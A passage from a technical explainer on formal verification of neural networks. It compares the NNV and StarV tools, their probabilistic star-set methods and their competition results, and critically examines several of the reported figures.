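The sets in these tests are extremely small. The largest δ was 2 × 10⁻⁷, and the picture could vary in only one direction, towards the attacked version. Even a pixel that the attack had turned from black to white would vary by only 0.00005 of one shade of grey. The tests show that the computation can be completed on a network of this size, but they provide almost no evidence about whether VGG resists changes that a camera or an attacker would make.

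Tran and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They argue that every method of the time, including their own, could handle large networks only with small input sets, and that the field had paid too much attention to network size. One reason for the limit is memory use. If 100 neurons in VGG19's first ReLU layer can have inputs of either sign, the star needs 100 extra images of 224 by 224 by 64 values, which take up about 2.4 gigabytes.

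### Relaxed reachability

The other reason is time. Convolutions were quick, but the ReLU and max-pooling layers were slow because they need linear programs. The group estimated that finding every range in a star of 224 by 224 by 32 values would take about 10 hours at a hundredth of a second per program. NNV avoids many of these programs by estimating the ranges first.

In 2021, Tran and his co-workers introduced relaxed reachability for semantic segmentation networks. It solves linear programs for only a chosen share of the uncertain neurons, such as those with the widest estimated ranges, and uses the rough estimates for the rest. The result is still sound because the estimates always contain the true range, but a rough estimate makes the triangle around a ReLU larger. The triangle's area is u|l|/2, where l and u are the neuron's lower and upper limits, so if an estimate doubles both limits,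 the area quadruples.

How much precision this costs depends on the network. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, ran the ordinary approximate star and a version relaxed by 50 percent on small networks:

| Test | Approximate star | Relaxed by 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, approaching intruder (20 cases) | 10 proved, 0.69 s each | 1 proved, 0.30 s each |
| ACAS Xu, intruder moving away (20 cases) | 9 proved, 0.90 s each | 1 proved, 0.30 s each |
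| Reinforcement-learning networks (50 cases) | 32 proved, 0.14 s each | 32 proved, 0.08 s each |

The relaxed version saved nearly half the time on the reinforcement-learning networks without losing any proofs. On ACAS Xu, it lost about nine in ten proofs and saved about half a second per case. NNV therefore tries relaxation first and moves on to more precise methods if that fails.

### Three versions of NNV

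| Version | Networks | New questions and methods |
|---|---|---|
| NNV (2020) | Feed-forward and convolutional networks, control loops | Safety and robustness, exact or approximate |
| NNV 2.0 (2023) | Adds recurrent and segmentation networks, and neural ODEs, whose layers follow differential equations | Relaxed reachability, standard file formats |
| NNV3 (2026) | Adds graph networks, video and 3D images, time series of varying length | Changes to a network's own weights, fairness, probabilistic guarantees |

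Tran led the first version of NNV and is a co-author of the second. He is not an author of NNV3, released in September 2026, but its new set types all use the same form as the star set. In VolumeStar, the centre is a video. GraphStar adds the connections of a graph, and in ModelStar the basis vectors represent changes in the network's weights.

ModelStar verifies networks whose weights may change, as when engineers round them to save memory, which they often do. When the weights of one layer could change by 0.2 percent of their range, roughly the effect of rounding to 8 bits, ModelStar proved 69 of 100 digit pictures safe, compared with 13 for an earlier method. VolumeStar proved 7 of 10 four-frame videos of digits safe.

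For networks too large to analyze with sets, NNV3 offers a weaker guarantee based on sampling. On a small object detector, it checked three requirements in about two minutes each. With 99.9 percent confidence, a new input drawn the same way as the samples has at least a 99.9 percent chance of giving an output inside the computed set. The guarantee doesn't rule out a rare failure, or one that an attacker searches for. Tumlin and colleagues present all these tests as demonstrations of feasibility rather than scale.

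### Standing among rival verifiers

The field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs every tool on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The scoring then gives each set of problems equal weight. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give these results for the main track:

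| Tool | 2025, of 7 | 2026, of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1st, 1,567 points | 1st, 2,344 points |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | 2nd, 2,279 points |
| NNV | 5th, 796 points | 5th, 1,150 points |
| n2v, NNV's successor in Python | did not enter | 8th, 985 points |
| nnenum, also based on stars | 6th, 740 points | 11th, 489 points |

StarV is not among the entrants in either year. NNV placed fifth in 2025 when the organisers checked counterexamples strictly, but sixth, behind nnenum, when they allowed for small rounding errors.

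NNV trails α,β-CROWN mostly in proofs. In 2026 it found 963 violations to α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but confirmed only 1,028 requirements to α,β-CROWN's 1,982. Some of those 1,028 may rest on the sampling method, which NNV also used in the competition, but the organisers recorded no wrong answers from NNV that year.

α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, uses bound propagation. Like DeepPoly, it keeps one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound for each neuron, which takes mostly matrix multiplication and no linear programs. Graphics processors do this very quickly. For an uncertain ReLU, any line y ≥ αx with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, and the program adjusts these slopes to get the tightest result.

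In the earlier toy network, which subtracts one copy of max(0, x) from another, a slope of 0 or 1 gives an upper limit of 1 on the output. A slope of ½ lowers the limit to 0.5, the same as the approximate star gives. If that limit is still too loose, the program splits the problem into two cases, x ≥ 0 and x < 0, and finds that the output is 0 in both.

The exact star method also splits cases, but it follows every case to the end of the network before checking the requirement. Branching stops work on a case as soon as a rough bound settles it, so only the hard cases need more work, and it can process many cases at once. NNV's star methods run only on ordinary processors. According to both competition reports, the best tools combine branching with bound propagation on graphics processors.

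Some such tools still use stars. Vibecheck, which came within 3 percent of the winning score, combines them with bound propagation, zonotopes and branching. Bak and Doug Wehbe at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

The competition mostly consists of yes-or-no questions about single networks, so NNV gets no credit for plotting a reachable set, listing every bad input or following a control loop. NNV has also competed in ARCH-COMP, a separate contest for control systems. In a comparison of 16 tools by Tumlin and colleagues, only NNV3 handles video and 3D images, changes to weights, and time series of varying length. Five other tools fully support control loops.

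Bound propagation can also handle some control problems without following the control loop through time. One set of competition problems from the α,β-CROWN team concerns a quadrotor drone and a Lyapunov function, a quantity that must fall at every step for the drone to settle. The verifier only has to prove that this quantity falls in one step from every state in a region. α,β-CROWN also supports transformers, the type of network used in today's language models, but NNV3 does not yet.

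## What has his own group added?

Tran's own group has worked mainly on computing how likely a network is to break a safety requirement and on reducing the memory needed to verify large networks. Its tool, StarV, does both. The probability is useful because networks that are all labelled "unsafe" can carry very different risks. *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks* (Goubault and Putot, 2024) lists results that Tran's group published in 2023 for nine ACAS Xu networks that all break the same requirement. If the inputs follow a bell curve, one network breaks it about twice in a billion cases and another about once in 22.

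### Stars with probabilities

A ProbStar is a star set whose weights follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve that engineers often use for measurement noise. Tran (2025), in *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*, writes the distribution of the weights α as N(μ, Σ). Here μ holds the mean of each weight, and Σ describes how much the weights vary and how they vary together. The probability of the ProbStar X is the chance that the weights satisfy the star's inequalities:

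Pr(X) = Pr(Cα ≤ d), with α ~ N(μ, Σ).

Affine maps don't change this probability, but a cut can lower it. Each output star of the exact method comes from its own part of the input region, so StarV can add up the probabilities of the parts that the network maps into the forbidden region.

In the earlier worked example, two inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the inputs that break the requirement fill a triangle with corners (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1) and (1, 1). Suppose the inputs are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability of the triangle is then

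∫ φ(x)[Φ(1) − Φ(1.5 − x)] dx ≈ 0.0098, for x from 0.5 to 1,

where φ is the height of the bell curve and Φ(t) is the chance of a value below t. An input therefore has a 0.98 percent chance of falling in the triangle. The whole square has a probability of 46.6 percent, so the chance is 2.1 percent for an input already known to lie in the square.

StarV reports the first kind of figure and the probability of the input set. It also gives a range that allows for the unchecked inputs outside the set. In the example, the range would run from 0.98 percent, if none of those inputs breaks the requirement, to 54.4 percent, if all of them do.

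The chance depends heavily on the assumed distribution. If the inputs are spread evenly over the square, it is 3.1 percent instead of 2.1. If their standard deviation is one third, which puts the limits three standard deviations from the mean, it is only 0.04 percent. In *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026) warn that choosing one precise distribution without good grounds can create false confidence, and they instead compute bounds that hold for a whole family of distributions.

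For ACAS Xu, Tran's group used the narrow kind of curve, centred on the middle of each input's permitted range. This choice is convenient but isn't based on measurements of real flights, so the results do not show how often an aircraft would get bad advice.

### Exact and filtered results

The exact method can be slow, and the triangle method described earlier cannot be applied directly because its extra weights have no known distribution. To save time, StarV drops every star whose probability is below a threshold as it works through the layers. The probability of a violation is then at least the total probability of the remaining violating stars, and at most that total plus the probability of all the dropped stars.

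In the StarV paper, Tran and colleagues computed bounds for 90 combinations of a network and a requirement in about 24 hours on 16 cores. They give details for three:

| Requirement and network | Method | Output stars | Probability of a violation | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, network 1-6 | Exact | 376,352 | 0.00000907 | 1,287 |
| 2, network 1-6 | Filtered | 4,874 | 0.0000039 to 0.0538 | 228 |
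| 3, network 1-7 | Exact | 500 | 0.986574 | 7.5 |
| 3, network 1-7 | Filtered | 190 | 0.984972 to 0.985307 | 6.6 |
| 4, network 1-9 | Exact | 471 | 0.989244 | 7.2 |
| 4, network 1-9 | Filtered | 142 | 0.989244 | 5.4 |

Under requirement 2, "clear of conflict" must not get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Requirements 3 and 4 concern an intruder straight ahead. The filtering threshold was one in 100,000.

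On network 1-6, filtering was 5.6 times faster, but the upper bound was almost 6,000 times the exact result because the dropped stars, though individually improbable, together accounted for about 5 percent of the probability. Filtering is therefore of little use for showing that a failure is rare, which engineers often want to know.

A higher threshold makes this worse. In Goubault and Putot's results for one network that controls a landing rocket, the exact method took 13,133 seconds and found no chance of a violation. With a threshold of one in 100,000, ProbStar took 2,216 seconds and could only show that the chance was at most 10.5 percent. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, ran the same case on a different computer with a threshold of one in 1,000. That run took 225 seconds, but the lower and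 upper bounds were 83 percentage points apart.

Li and colleagues offer a faster alternative. They sample inputs at random to find roughly where the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs lies, divide the input space into boxes along it, and use bound propagation to prove each box entirely safe or entirely unsafe. On all nine ACAS Xu networks tested, their method gave bounds that were closer together than filtered ProbStar's and took 15 to 88 percent as long. Their method ran on a graphics processor while ProbStar ran on ordinary processors, so the difference in bounds is better evidence than the difference in speed. About 1.3 percentage points of the width of each ProbStar interval appear to come from inputs outside the checked range.

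### How exact are the exact results?

The exact result for network 1-6 implies about 91 violations in 10 million random inputs. When Tran and colleagues sampled 10 million, they found a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷, or four violations. Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap, because four violations fit a true probability of between about one in ten million and one in a million, well below the exact result of nine in a million. The StarV paper reports both figures without explaining the difference.

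The most likely cause is the last step of the calculation. No simple formula gives the Gaussian probability of a region with many flat sides, so the program estimates it numerically, and the probabilities are inexact even though the sets are exact. For network 1-6 it must estimate the probabilities of 80,621 violating stars, which average about 10⁻¹⁰ each. The group's 2023 result for the same case was 1.87 × 10⁻⁵, twice the later one. Repeat runs of the 2023 program on a different computer gave between 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.56 × 10⁻⁵, depending on the number of processor cores. These errors alone don't explain a figure as low as 4 × 10⁻⁷, so the sampling test may also have a fault.

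Li and colleagues' table gives ProbStar's upper bound on safety for this network as 0.997192, which implies a much higher figure of at least 0.28 percent. That entry is probably a misprint, because the entries for the other eight networks match the group's 2023 results, and those results would put this one at about 0.999997.

Network 1-7 gives a clearer check because the correct answer is known. Goubault and Putot found that every allowed input breaks requirement 3, so the probability of a violation equals the probability of the input set, 0.986574. StarV's exact method returns this number, but its filtered bounds miss it by about 0.13 percentage points. The error is small, but it shows that the filtered bounds are not strict guarantees. Goubault and Putot present guaranteed bounds as an advantage of their own method over ProbStar. But their bounds can be wide, such as 0 to 2 percent for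 the probability of a violation in network 1-6.

### Requirements that involve time

Many requirements for machines are about how long something lasts or what happens next. ProbStar Temporal Logic is a formal language for such requirements, with operators for "always" and "eventually" over a fixed number of steps. StarV first computes a machine's possible states at each step as ProbStars. It then turns each condition into inequalities on the weights that describe the starting state. To find the chance that a car is too close at two successive steps, it combines the inequalities for both steps. Multiplying the two separate probabilities would be wrong, because a car that is too close at one step is likely to be too close at the next.

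Tran illustrates the language with a car following another. With the same safe gap as in the earlier cruise-control test, the formula is

◇[0,T] (gap ≤ safe gap ∧ □[0,5] gap ≤ safe gap).

◇ means "at some step", ∧ means "and", and □ means "at every step". The formula is true if, at some step up to T, the gap is too small and stays too small for the next five steps. It describes a failure, so a low probability is good. Tran paraphrases it as a rule that if the cars are too close, they stay too close for five steps, but that rule would also be true of cars that never get too close.

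The failure can begin at any of several steps, and the sets of starting states that lead to it can overlap. For two sets S₁ and S₂, the program has to subtract the overlap:

Pr(S₁ or S₂) = Pr(S₁) + Pr(S₂) − Pr(S₁ and S₂).

The full sum can have 2ⁿ − 1 terms for n sets, or about a million for 20 sets, so StarV can compute lower and upper bounds instead.

Tran reports a failure probability of about 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ for T = 10, 1.9 percent for T = 20 and 1.2 percent for T = 30. The last two figures cannot both be right for the same system and starting states, because any run that fails by step 20 has also failed by step 30. Tran does not explain the drop.

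In the StarV paper, Tran and colleagues tested a different cruise-control requirement and compared StarV with NeuroSymbolic, an earlier method that turns the control loop and the requirement into one large network and computes the margin by which the requirement holds. Two of StarV's Toyota co-authors, Hoxha and Fainekos, also helped develop NeuroSymbolic.

| Steps | StarV (seconds) | NeuroSymbolic (seconds) | StarV's probability | NeuroSymbolic's margin |
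|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 13.5 | 0.9512 | 26.9 to 48.2 |
| 20 | 5.9 | 76.0 | 0.9512 | 26.9 to 48.2 |
| 30 | 9.1 | 137.2 | 0.9512 | 26.9 to 48.2 |
| 50 | 29.0 | 356.7 | 0.9512 | 24.1 to 44.3 |

StarV was 8 to 15 times faster. Its constant result of 0.9512 is almost certainly the probability of the input set, rather than evidence of a 5 percent chance of failure. The margin is positive throughout, so every allowed starting state meets the requirement. Also, 0.9512 is, to four digits, the chance that four independent normal values all fall within 2.5 standard deviations of their means. Tran and colleagues do not say where the number comes from. If this reading is correct, the test shows that StarV is fast, but not that it can measure a small risk of failure.

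The group has also applied the language to nine linear systems with up to 10,000 variables, using the same kind of simulation shortcut as Tran's earlier work on very large systems.

### Saving memory on large images

When only some pixels can change, most of the memory an ImageStar uses in the early layers holds zeros. The first layer of the photo classifier VGG16 has 64 filters of 3 by 3 pixels, so each changed value can affect at most 576 of the layer's 3.2 million outputs.

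SparseImageStar stores only the non-zero values and their positions. It flattens each image into a column, which would normally separate neighbouring pixels, but StarV recalculates the positions as a filter slides over the image, so it never rebuilds the full image. In a test with 20 changed pixels, the sparse version needed at most 39 megabytes, compared with 590 for the ordinary one.

Tran and colleagues then tried to prove, with a time limit of 12 hours, that VGG16 gives the same answer when selected pixels in one picture of corn change slightly.

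| Changed pixels | SparseImageStar (seconds) | nnenum (seconds) | β-CROWN (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 643 | 744 | 26,782 |
| 400 | 1,089 | 1,355 | timeout |
| 1,000 | 2,512 | timeout | timeout |
| 3,000 | 7,709 | out of memory | timeout |

NNV, DeepPoly and StarV's ordinary ImageStar ran out of memory on all four cases, while Marabou and α,β-CROWN reached the time limit. The result is an advance in memory use, but the comparison is not entirely even because nnenum and the two CROWN programs worked on a converted version of the network that replaces max pooling with ReLUs.

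The changes were also extremely small, with each pixel moving by at most 0.001/255 of the full brightness scale, or a thousandth of one shade of grey. An ordinary image file stores only whole shades, so the original picture is the only such file in the tested set. The largest case started with 3,000 weights and ended with 4,871. The approximate method adds a weight for each uncertain neuron, which suggests that fewer than 1,900 of VGG16's roughly 13.5 million ReLU neurons could switch between on and off. The proof therefore has the same limit as the earlier VGG tests.

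On three small networks for recognizing handwritten digits, StarV proved almost exactly the same cases as NNV and was up to 8 times faster. On the largest network, sparse storage was usually slower than StarV's ordinary ImageStar because there was less wasted memory to save.

### Recurrent networks

Recurrent networks carry information forward from one item of a sequence to the next. The two common types that StarV supports, LSTM and GRU, control this memory by multiplying one curved function by another. StarV encloses the surface of this product in a three-dimensional shape because it cannot split the product into a few linear pieces, as it does a ReLU.

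The set it uses, SparseStar, saves memory by removing redundant basis vectors and storing only the non-zero entries of the constraints. It can also drop older weights, which loses some of the dependence between neurons. In a test on handwritten digits with changes over two time steps, the most precise version proved at least as many cases as auto_LiRPA, a bound-propagation program, and proved more as the allowed changes grew. The faster settings proved fewer cases. These are yes-or-no proofs, because StarV does not yet compute probabilities for recurrent networks.

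### Limits and plans

StarV can compute probabilities only for networks with piecewise linear activation functions, such as the ReLU. In a control loop, the machine's equations must also be linear, which rules out even the car model with friction from the earlier cruise-control test. The time requirements cover a limited number of separate steps, not continuous time. Li and colleagues' method isn't restricted to piecewise linear activation functions, and they tested it on networks with the tanh function.

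Xiang (2025) lists three aims for his joint project with Tran: a language for both kinds of safety question, methods that need less memory, and ways to assess a whole system. ProbStar Temporal Logic and SparseImageStar address the first two. The third is harder because an error in one of a car's networks changes what the others receive. Xiang and Tran plan to test their methods on small F1Tenth self-driving cars and in the matching simulator.

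For systems with several networks, Tran and colleagues plan to use the graph approach described earlier. They expect the main difficulty to be tracking how the reachable sets depend on each other, followed by the amount of computation. They have developed methods that model moving people and vehicles from camera and laser data while a robot is running, but have not fully built them into StarV. They also plan to add fairness checks and bound propagation.

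The group's most ambitious plan is to verify large language models with the same graph approach and a new "algebra" of stars and ProbStars. The StarV paper does not explain how. The present ProbStar method could not handle a standard transformer, because its attention layers multiply varying quantities together and weight them with a curved function, softmax. Size is another obstacle, because the exact method already produces hundreds of thousands of stars for a small ACAS Xu network.
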